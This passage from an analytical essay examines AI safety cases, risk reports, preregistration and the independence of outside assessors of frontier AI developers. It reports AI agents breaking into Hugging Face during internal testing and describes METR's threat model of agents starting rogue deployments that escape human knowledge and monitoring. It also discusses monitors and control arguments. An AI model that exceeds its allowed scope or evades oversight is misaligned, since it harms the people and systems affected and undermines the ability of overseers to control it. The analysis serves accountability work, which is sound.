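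Asking analysts to show that a system is unsafe, rather than safe, still leaves at least two problems. An analyst who tries and fails must explain why the attempt was good enough, as AI developers must for elicitation. A company can also pay its analysts to find faults and then give them too little time. Barrett and colleagues avoided the second problem when they applied Leveson's approach to DeepMind's scheming case, because they did not work for DeepMind.

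### The defence of safety cases

Practitioners have replied to Leveson in several ways. Tracy White, who had written a number of safety cases, accepted in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that an author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but doubted that this amounts to confirmation bias, because an author can only claim what the evidence supports. That describes an honest author following the method properly, but it does not answer the worry that the author decides which evidence to look for.

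Others in the field accept more of the criticism. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety-case researchers at York, call this worry credible, but they reject the charge that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development.

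The most detailed defence comes from Peter Wilkinson, who regulated the British offshore oil industry from 1991 to 2001. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he agrees that confirmation bias matters but argues that Leveson gives too little attention to the regulator. British and Australian offshore regulators are supposed to challenge each safety case rigorously, and he thought their staff had higher pay and status than their American counterparts. On this view, a one-sided argument does little harm if a capable regulator challenges it.

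Wilkinson also disputes the suggestion that companies wanted safety cases because they made regulation easier. Britain required them offshore after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who also led the inquiry into that disaster, concluded that fixed rules alone were not enough. According to Wilkinson, writing a safety case was neither cheap nor easy, and it made companies take more responsibility for their own risks.

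Wilkinson is also doubtful about replacing safety cases with fixed rules. Leveson compared safety cases with the US Navy's rules for nuclear submarines. Wilkinson replied that fixed rules are possible there because the navy operates a small number of similar designs. Offshore platforms differ widely, and many companies run them. Frontier AI is more like the oil industry in this respect, but the navy's example suggests that fixed rules could work for the parts of AI development that stay the same from model to model.

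British authorities responded to Nimrod by trying to improve safety cases rather than abandon them. Haddon-Cave himself called them "invaluable" when used properly. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates British nuclear sites, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the same failings. These documents describe failings that reviewers can check for, but they don't show that the new safety cases are better.

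### How good is the evidence that safety cases work?

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson pointed out that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. Even if she were right, the higher rates would be weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea may be more dangerous than the work in the other industries.

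The evidence in favour of safety cases is also thin. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites an estimate that safety cases in the North Sea saved more than twice what they cost. The estimate compares the actual number of accidents with the number expected from the industry's earlier record. The industry changed in other ways over the same period, so some of that saving may have had other causes.

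Wilkinson relies on a review that the consultancy Vectra wrote for the British safety regulator in 2003. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations in such a structured way. Others questioned whether the benefits justified the expense. But Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits, and people who have spent a year writing a safety case may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

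Habli and colleagues call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They found little beyond interviews, reviews of other literature and accounts of successful projects. They think researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives, including strict standards, instead of asking whether safety cases work, because a safety case takes money and attention that a company could use for other safety work. This is hard to do because few companies publish their safety cases, and no company will build a second identical plant to serve as a control.

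Disasters are also too rare to show whether safety cases work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has one major accident every 20 years on average, and that safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without an accident would be about 61% with safety cases and 37% without them, so such a record would be only about 1.6 times as likely if safety cases worked. Regulators will probably never have enough accident data to prove whether the method works.

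### What carries over to AI

The people who failed in these cases had different motives, products and rules, but they used their discretion at similar points in their safety arguments. AI developers make comparable choices in theirs.

| Choice in another industry | Comparable choice in an AI safety case |
|---|---|
| Treating 30 years of flying as proof that the Nimrod was safe | Treating months of public use as proof that a model will not cause a rare catastrophe |
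| Rating an MCAS failure as major because pilots would respond quickly | Rating a model's misbehaviour as manageable because staff would stop it in time |
| Simulating the nose-down movement without the other warnings | Choosing a proxy task that leaves out a difficult part of the real activity |
| Giving a rival drug at a dose that makes it look worse | Testing a model without the tools or fine-tuning that would bring out its abilities |
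| Setting a wide margin for non-inferiority | Setting a generous pass mark, or comparing a model with an already dangerous rival |

Past safety is better evidence about frequent harms than about rare ones. If a model has been in use for three months without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen less than about 12 times a year at that level of use. The objective in Buhl and colleagues' example is less than one in ten million per year. METR's use of public experience with Claude Opus 4.6 was more reasonable because it was asking whether the model had visibly automated research, which people would have had many opportunities to notice.

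The response time assumed for 737 MAX pilots is most relevant to control arguments. The figure came from guidance, nobody tested it under realistic conditions, and it proved misleading. The 30 minutes that OpenAI gave its staff to deal with a serious alarm may be ample, but a developer relying on such a limit should test it on staff who don't know an alarm is coming, and should include the confusing signals that might accompany a real incident.

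The failures of independent checking also apply to AI safety cases. QinetiQ was formally independent, but it didn't read the reports. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had formal duties to the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries. Neither case shows how much better a different arrangement would have worked. A field experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat offers more direct evidence on that question.

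Supporters of AI safety cases often point out that other dangerous industries use them, but Feakins and colleagues say this is a good argument only if AI developers adopt those industries' methods. Some AI researchers have suggested that evidence about a company's organisation and culture matters mainly for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues think it may matter more for highly capable ones, and the Nimrod and 737 MAX accidents support this view, since organisational failures contributed heavily to both.

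### Where AI is different

Drug researchers have had decades to agree on how to run a trial. They can assign patients at random, many diseases have standard measures of improvement, and companies must register many trials in advance. Company-sponsored trials still produce more favourable results than other trials. AI developers have no settled way to measure whether a model could help an attacker or is hiding what it can do, so they have more choice in how they test, and reviewers have fewer standards for challenging those choices. This gives some reason to expect at least as much bias in AI developers' safety cases, but nobody has measured it.

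Measuring the effect of commercial pressure on AI safety cases would take far more safety cases than exist. If the effect were as large as Lundh and colleagues' figure suggests for drug studies, a change from 50% favourable to about 64%, researchers would need roughly 200 safety cases from developers and 200 from outsiders to have a good chance of detecting it. The ten documents compared earlier are too few to show an effect of that size.

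AI also lacks the strong regulator on whom Wilkinson's defence depends. An offshore company in Britain or Australia cannot operate without a safety case, and a specialist regulator examines it. Buhl and colleagues listed the capacity to review safety cases as one of the main things that AI developers and governments still had to build. The American aviation regulator failed to understand MCAS, although it had far more experience of aircraft than any government has of frontier AI. If reviewers are scarce, the British offshore record is weak evidence of how well AI safety cases will work, even if it is as good as its defenders believe.

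AI models change quickly, which makes their safety cases even harder to review. The Nimrod's design was decades old when BAE began its safety case, and an approved drug keeps the same chemical composition. OpenAI, however, released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, so a review of GPT-6 Astra that took as long as Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's case would have ended after the successor went on sale. Even one change during development can leave reviewers with an argument about an outdated version of the product, as happened when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

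Fast change is also the best reason for keeping some form of safety case. Wilkinson argued that rules could never have kept up with offshore technology and would have discouraged new safety measures. The same is probably true of AI. A rule that names a particular test can become useless once models score close to the maximum, as they did on Anthropic's tests of research skill.

AI has an advantage over the older industries because its tests are easier to repeat. Repeating a drug trial takes years and requires new patients, and nobody can crash an aircraft repeatedly to see how real crews respond. An outsider with access to a model can rerun many of its developer's tests within days, using a different prompt, stronger tools or a stricter pass mark. That would expose a convenient choice of test much sooner than in drug trials, but the developer decides who gets access.

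## Would a different document or a different author reduce the bias?

Leveson's answer to confirmation bias was to have safety analysts try to show that a system is unsafe rather than safe. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that AI companies should take a middle course and publish risk reports, which set out the evidence for and against risk without having to conclude that the system is safe.

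Greenblatt's risk report would cover the whole company instead of a single model. It would describe misbehaviour by models, security incidents, and mistakes that could increase the risk later. It would also say whether the company had kept its safety commitments, what relevant employees thought of the risks, and where the evidence was too thin to rule out a danger. Readers should get all the significant private information about the risk. The authors would have to judge which evidence matters without having to say how high the risk is.

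One of his reasons is that he thinks researchers will reason worse about whether a model is safe if they set out to argue that it is. He also expects that a company without a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, so its staff would feel pressure to make a weak case look good. He considers shared evidence more useful than a verdict because people disagree so much about the risks from powerful AI. And he thinks current safety policies are so weak and vague that checking whether a company complies with them isn't enough.

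His prediction that companies would go ahead anyway has a mixed record. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn when it could not show that the model would stay within the scope of its tasks.

### The burden of proof

Greenblatt sets out the main objection to his own proposal. A developer that has to make a safety case must show that its model is safe, and should stop if it can't, whereas one that only has to report on risk can go ahead if it finds no evidence of danger. It can most easily avoid finding such evidence by not looking for it. Suppose nobody has tested whether a model could sabotage its developer's research. A safety case would fail because one of its claims would have no support, but the developer could truthfully write in a risk report that it knew of no sabotage.

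Even an honest search may reveal very little. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test with no failures should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 in 100 test prompts or to 1 in 200. If it gives none in 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, the reader should be about 93% confident that the lower rate is correct. But if the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result justifies only about 56% confidence. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000 and the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that the higher rate is correct.

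For very rare harms, a developer that reports finding no danger tells readers almost nothing about the risk. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it has to find another kind of evidence or withhold the model.

Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he expects that an emphasis on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones and make employees less likely to look for signs of danger. He also doubts that governments or the public would take strong action just because a developer had failed to prove its model safe. He would like developers to announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They might also attempt a safety case and include it in the risk report, along with criticism of it.

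The disagreement depends partly on how often a company acts on the dangers it finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company recognises four of every ten dangerous models when it writes safety cases and eight when it writes risk reports. If it always stops when a safety case fails but acts on only a quarter of the warnings in risk reports, it stops four models with safety cases and two with risk reports. If it acts on only a quarter of the warnings either way, as Greenblatt might expect, it stops one model with safety cases and two with risk reports. Risk reports also warn outsiders about the six models that the company recognised as dangerous but released.

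A commenter on a forum copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* was unsure how risk reports would fit into regulation. A regulator can reject a safety case and refuse approval, but a risk report need not end in a claim that anyone can reject. Another commenter mentioned that companies needn't tie risk reports to new releases, which could help the authors because they would no longer be writing to meet a launch date.

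Greenblatt's idea of putting a safety case inside the risk report would keep much of the burden of proof on the developer. It would have to say whether it could make the case and, if not, which claim had failed. A regulator could then base its decision on that answer.

### Does the task change the writer?

Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper on the four types of argument, has a more favourable view of writing safety cases. He expects most of their value to come from helping researchers think more clearly. Working on them led him to notice that a model might misbehave too rarely for tests to reveal it, but often enough to matter in use. For example, if a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss the problem about 90% of the time. The problem will still occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily.

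Clymer nevertheless prefers risk reports to safety cases as public documents in the near term, because safety cases take more work and restrict developers more, which makes it harder to win political support for them. His position is compatible with much of Greenblatt's. A company could write safety cases internally to find holes in its reasoning, and publish the evidence in a risk report.

Both men rely on their own judgement of how researchers think. An experiment could test that judgement by asking one group to argue that a model is safe and another to report the evidence on both sides, then counting how many planted flaws each group finds.

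Another reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its authors much more willing to write about extreme dangers. Greenblatt also lists what the report should contain, so he proposes more than a new name. But he accepts that companies may still pressure their staff to play down concerns.

Anthropic has tried a different document, the risk report. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He disliked this because he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expects authors to find it easier to be honest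 in a risk report, because they only have to describe the level of risk, whatever it is.

This is unusually direct testimony from inside a developer that commercial pressure favours inability arguments. Karnofsky was defending a change he had led, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but he also had a reason not to embarrass his employer. His solution reduces the pressure to hide a bad finding, but it does so by making the finding less likely to stop a release.

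Anthropic's record so far supports both sides. Its flawed survey of 16 employees appeared in a document called a Risk Report, so changing the document's name did not remove the problem. But Anthropic ran the survey under the old policy, when alarming answers could have forced it to adopt expensive safeguards, which fits Karnofsky's account. Anthropic gave a higher risk rating in August 2026, as one might expect if the authors felt freer to be candid, but its models had also become more capable.

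Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly deals with the worry that a company won't look for danger. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds. It must publish a report every three to six months and show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

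However, Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. Anthropic must get an outside review only if its oversight trust requests one, or if the report is both heavily redacted and about a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research. Under these rules, Anthropic's disputed judgement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of that threshold would also help it avoid a compulsory review.

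### METR as the author

Greenblatt would ideally have outsiders write the risk report. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the closest example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR assessed the AI agents they were using internally between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four. METR assessed the companies over a fixed period, so it did not have to finish in time for a product launch, and no company could leave out an internal model just because the company did not plan to sell it.

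METR also chose the threat model. It examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the robustness that agents could achieve to increase substantially in the following months.

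This sounds more alarming than Anthropic's rating of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 as very low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic understated the risk. Agents might be able to start a small rogue deployment and still be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas METR had published its review of Anthropic's research claims under terms that gave Anthropic a veto. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But they could remove or anonymise any of their own non-public information. METR judged that nothing they removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report says so, but it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without notice to readers.

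Any company could also withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. This creates a selection problem much like the one with hidden tests. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had withdrawn, readers would see four fairly reassuring results and have no reason to suspect that there were others. There is no evidence that this happened, but Grossman's argument that buyers punish silence doesn't apply when buyers don't know that anyone has stayed silent.

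METR acknowledges that it made compromises to preserve its relationships with the companies. It contested relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although these might have given the worst performer a commercial reason to improve. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The companies gave up control over the threat model and the argument but kept considerable control over the evidence readers saw.

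### Fixing the test before the result

A developer that runs five tests and reports only the one its model passed can mislead readers as easily in a risk report as in a safety case. One remedy is preregistration, in which the developer records its claims, tests and pass marks before it knows the results.

Several researchers have proposed preregistration for AI evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators register their hypotheses, methods, decision criteria and expected score after building a test but before running it. Kaur proposes registering the categories of harm as well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to state which results would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration the most important protection against rationalising results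 afterwards, and says it is virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. The study also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety.

Preregistration would expose a developer that moved a pass mark after seeing the score. It would also have helped with Anthropic's survey if the company had decided beforehand to query either every answer or none. But preregistration can't make a developer obey its own rule, as xAI showed when it released Grok Code Fast 1 despite its published limit on dishonesty.

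To prevent hidden selection, developers would have to register every test before running it for the first time. Otherwise, a developer could run five tests privately, register the one its model passed and run that one again. A model that had passed by luck might well fail the second time, but if the test missed what the model could do, the model would pass again, and registration would make a selected result look more trustworthy than it was. An outsider with access to the developer's computing records might be able to detect the earlier runs.

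A developer can also register a bad test. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for two red-teaming methods. The first gets harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. When it gets none from a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. The second gets harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, so the same result lowers the odds only to two-thirds. Five clean results from the second method are weaker evidence of safety than one from the first. A developer that registers only how often its method succeeds against dangerous models will make the two methods look equally good.

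Anthropic says in its policy that it can't specify in detail, far in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is changing too fast. That is a good reason not to fix the tests in a policy meant to last for years, but a developer can still register a test the week before running it. If the scoring program turns out to be broken, the developer can correct it after the run, as long as it reports the change and both scores.

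Some test plans would help attackers if developers published them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details from their reports to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers could do the same with test plans.

Registration also has a limited effect if the developer still chooses what to test, as the results of industry-sponsored drug trials suggest. Kaur argues that independent evaluation addresses a conflict of interest that better methods cannot resolve.

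### A template from the regulator

A regulator could also issue a template that every developer had to fill in. For AI, this is still mostly hypothetical. AISI helped write the hacking template, but it isn't a regulator. The EU Code already standardizes part of the content with its mandatory list of risks, and the guidance on acceptable arguments that Buhl and colleagues suggested would standardize more.

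McCaslin and colleagues have written an adaptable three-page reporting template and invite regulators to use it. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The template covers chemical and biological tests, but they think extending it to hacking or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy. Developers would report how many times they ran each test, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and which safeguards were active. A model tested with its filters on may look less dangerous than it would after someone finds a way around them. Developers would also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

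A template's main advantage is that readers can see the gaps. If every developer has to state how many times it ran a test, a blank space looks suspicious, and Grossman's reasoning begins to apply again. A developer could still write "one" after running the test five times, but that would be a false statement, which regulators can punish more easily than an omission.

A template would do less about the choice of test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that their template covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer could fill in every box honestly after running a test that no model would fail. It could also mention a harm as a formality, as xAI did when it named manipulation without explaining how it would address it. A box for the level of risk at which the company would act would have made that gap obvious. As Boeing's classification of MCAS shows, a company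 may also be able to put a danger in a category where the difficult questions don't apply.

The regulator may also write a bad template. It knows less about the models than the developers do and will probably ask them for help, which gives them a chance to shape the questions. But a regulator that can accept any adequate argument may come under political pressure to accept a weak one, and fixed questions make it harder to hide that an argument is weak. To keep a template from going out of date, the regulator could fix the questions and let developers choose the tests. For example, it could require them to report every run of every test they rely on.

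## Can independent reviewers correct the bias while developers control access and payment?

Outside reviewers have no product to sell, but they may depend on the company under review for work, money and information. Four economists ran a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, to measure how much this dependence can matter.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure a fixed list of pollutants. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 of these plants into two groups and worked with the regulator to change the rules for one group for two years.

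In the reformed group, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

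Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was clearest for airborne particles, where auditors put 93% of plants within the limit but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors also put 73% of plants just under the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the engineers' readings. Some auditors probably measured nothing. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample.

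The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants they were assigned to than at plants that had hired them, so the difference came mainly from the arrangement rather than the honesty of particular auditors. Plants responded by reducing average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants.

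Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Under the old system, hired auditors misreported even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who cheated.

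### Five conditions of independence

The experiment suggests five questions to ask about any reviewer: who selects the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, what the reviewer can see, and who controls publication. The Gujarat reform changed who selected the auditors and who paid them, and added checks on the auditors. The plants already had little control over the other three, because the regulator had fixed the list of pollutants, auditors could take samples on site, and their reports went to the regulator as well as the plant. However, the plants knew when the auditors were coming, so they could run more cleanly that day.

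A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for one that will approve its model, which can bias the outcome even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would each approve a particular dangerous model with probability 20%, independently of one another. A developer with a randomly assigned auditor gets approval 20% of the time. If the developer can instead sound out all five and hire one that would approve, it gets approval about 67% of the time.

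Besides the fee for one review, a reviewer may hope for repeat business or a job. The consultancy Accenture has an assessment arrangement with Anthropic and is also its commercial partner in bringing Claude to large companies, so it could lose more than an audit fee by offending Anthropic. Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because a non-profit that wants to study frontier models still needs developers to give it access.

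The scope of a review matters most for the choice of argument. In the earlier hacking example, a reviewer asked only to check that the model fails the 20 hardest challenges could rerun them and honestly confirm the result without seeing the other 80. This would be true even if a regulator chose and paid the reviewer and nobody could edit the report.

OpenAI described the reviewers' job similarly a year before it invited assessors to work inside the company. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about critical capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI also hoped that these assessments would protect it against blind spots, but reviewers are more likely to find blind spots if someone other than the company decides what they examine.

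Reviewers who choose their own scope often have to give up access. Barrett and colleagues could challenge any part of DeepMind's scheming case, but they had to work mostly from published documents. Reviewers who want to see internal models and records have to negotiate with the developer, which can ask for control over other parts of the review in return.

### The terms of recent AI reviews

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce had agreed to be embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to internal models, data or staff. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, had set out its own terms three days earlier in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these agreements with METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports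 and with the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Condition | Gujarat after the reform | METR's reviews of Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Researchers, at random | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's staff |
| Who pays | A central pool | Nobody | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| Who sets the scope | The regulator | Anthropic's report sets the subject; METR may criticise the argument | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement |
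| What reviewers can see | Samples taken at the plant | The report, and private material that Anthropic shares | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who controls publication | Reports go to the regulator | METR writes; Anthropic had a general veto during the pilot | Assessors write; OpenAI can request redactions |

METR took no payment from Anthropic but signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's veto did not stop METR from publishing a harsh review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, which suggests Anthropic was willing to tolerate criticism. But a veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer may soften a passage to avoid a fight. If a developer blocked a whole review, readers might never learn it existed.

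METR could also challenge Anthropic's choice of argument to some extent. It objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, and it recommended other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning. A reviewer confined to checking the survey results would have had no reason to raise either point. However, METR was reviewing only one section of the report, so the absence of a section on hacking was outside its task.

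### What the four assessors will examine

Before this programme, OpenAI usually decided how to present outsiders' findings. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had added a layer of validation for key risks. It reported their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports.

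OpenAI had already published its preferences in September, naming four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is reasonable when the finding is a security hole that attackers could use, but harder to justify when the finding is that an argument doesn't support its conclusion.

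Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to thezvi, who quotes the announcements at length, they will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three would support a trustworthiness argument, and the last would support a control argument. Apollo could find any of them false, which would be a serious problem for OpenAI. But none of them concerns whether OpenAI should have a threshold for manipulation, or whether its threshold for severe harm is too high.

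METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can follow up on what it finds, which gives it more freedom than a reviewer checking a list of claims. But OpenAI admits in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment and also asked to analyse internal incidents.

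Transluce comes closest to reviewing OpenAI's choice of evidence. It will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it could report that the company measures the wrong things. It will see only selected tests and has six weeks for the review. The two intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would be particularly useful because a test can't bias a release decision if the company ignores the result.

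Goodfire, a different kind of assessor, studies what happens inside models and will use its software to help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence, but few auditors could stay neutral about a client that might buy them.

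OpenAI says that these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and complement its safety cases. This focus matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. But all four assessors examine only the part of the argument that OpenAI selected. The agreements do not assign anyone to decide whether the company has left out a harm or compared its models with the wrong baseline.

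### Redactions, interviews and attestation

OpenAI can see Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under similar terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, much of the evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so a company could often find a legitimate reason to ask for an embarrassing passage to be removed.

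Both assessors can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what access OpenAI refused. In this respect the arrangement is more informative than METR's Frontier Risk Report, because readers can learn that information is missing.

Transluce's staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish any results about such models. If the agreement had covered GPT-6.1 Astra while OpenAI was withholding it, Transluce could not have told the public what its tests of the model had shown. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. The committee's members will therefore know more than the public, but they belong to the organisation under review.

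Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee in an interview only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and employees' mistakes. But it also gives the company a say over whether testimony about its conduct is published, and such testimony is often hard to confirm from documents.

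OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview freely. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without prior approval. Suppose five people in a department of 100 know about a flaw in a safety case, and an assessor can interview 20. If the assessor picks the 20 at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is 68%. If the company picks them, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%. Even a company choosing in good faith might leave out all five, because it would naturally send the people who built the safety case and believe in it.

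### "Employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees point out what outsiders are missing.

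Transluce acknowledged that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's, although it would see internal information that outside evaluators generally had not seen before. METR had said in October that an outsider studying unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee working on similar questions, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of the magazine's criticism concerns terms that the parties themselves disclosed.

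OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There are good reasons to limit access, since an outsider with full access could leak everything, deliberately or through a hacked laptop, and a stolen model would be far more dangerous than a flawed report about one.

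These reasons explain some of the restrictions better than others. Security might justify making assessors work on the company's machines, as Transluce will, and screening them for conflicts of interest. Security is a weaker reason for limiting which employees they can talk to, and it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September. thezvi noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He welcomed the agreements as a first step but worried that the company was retreating from the pledge.

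Employee-like access would not have been enough by itself, because an assessor with an ordinary employee's rights could see a great deal but couldn't publish it. Apollo and Transluce will have less access than many employees but will be able to publish more of what they find. thezvi also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

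Access is also of little use without time. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated it inside OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The investigation nevertheless revealed a great deal about the attack, so limited access is much better than none. But a company can make a review shallow without refusing any requests, by handing over more records than the reviewers have time to read.

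### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside reviewers depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, three recently dismissed safety researchers claimed that OpenAI had dismissed them for such conversations, but OpenAI denied this.

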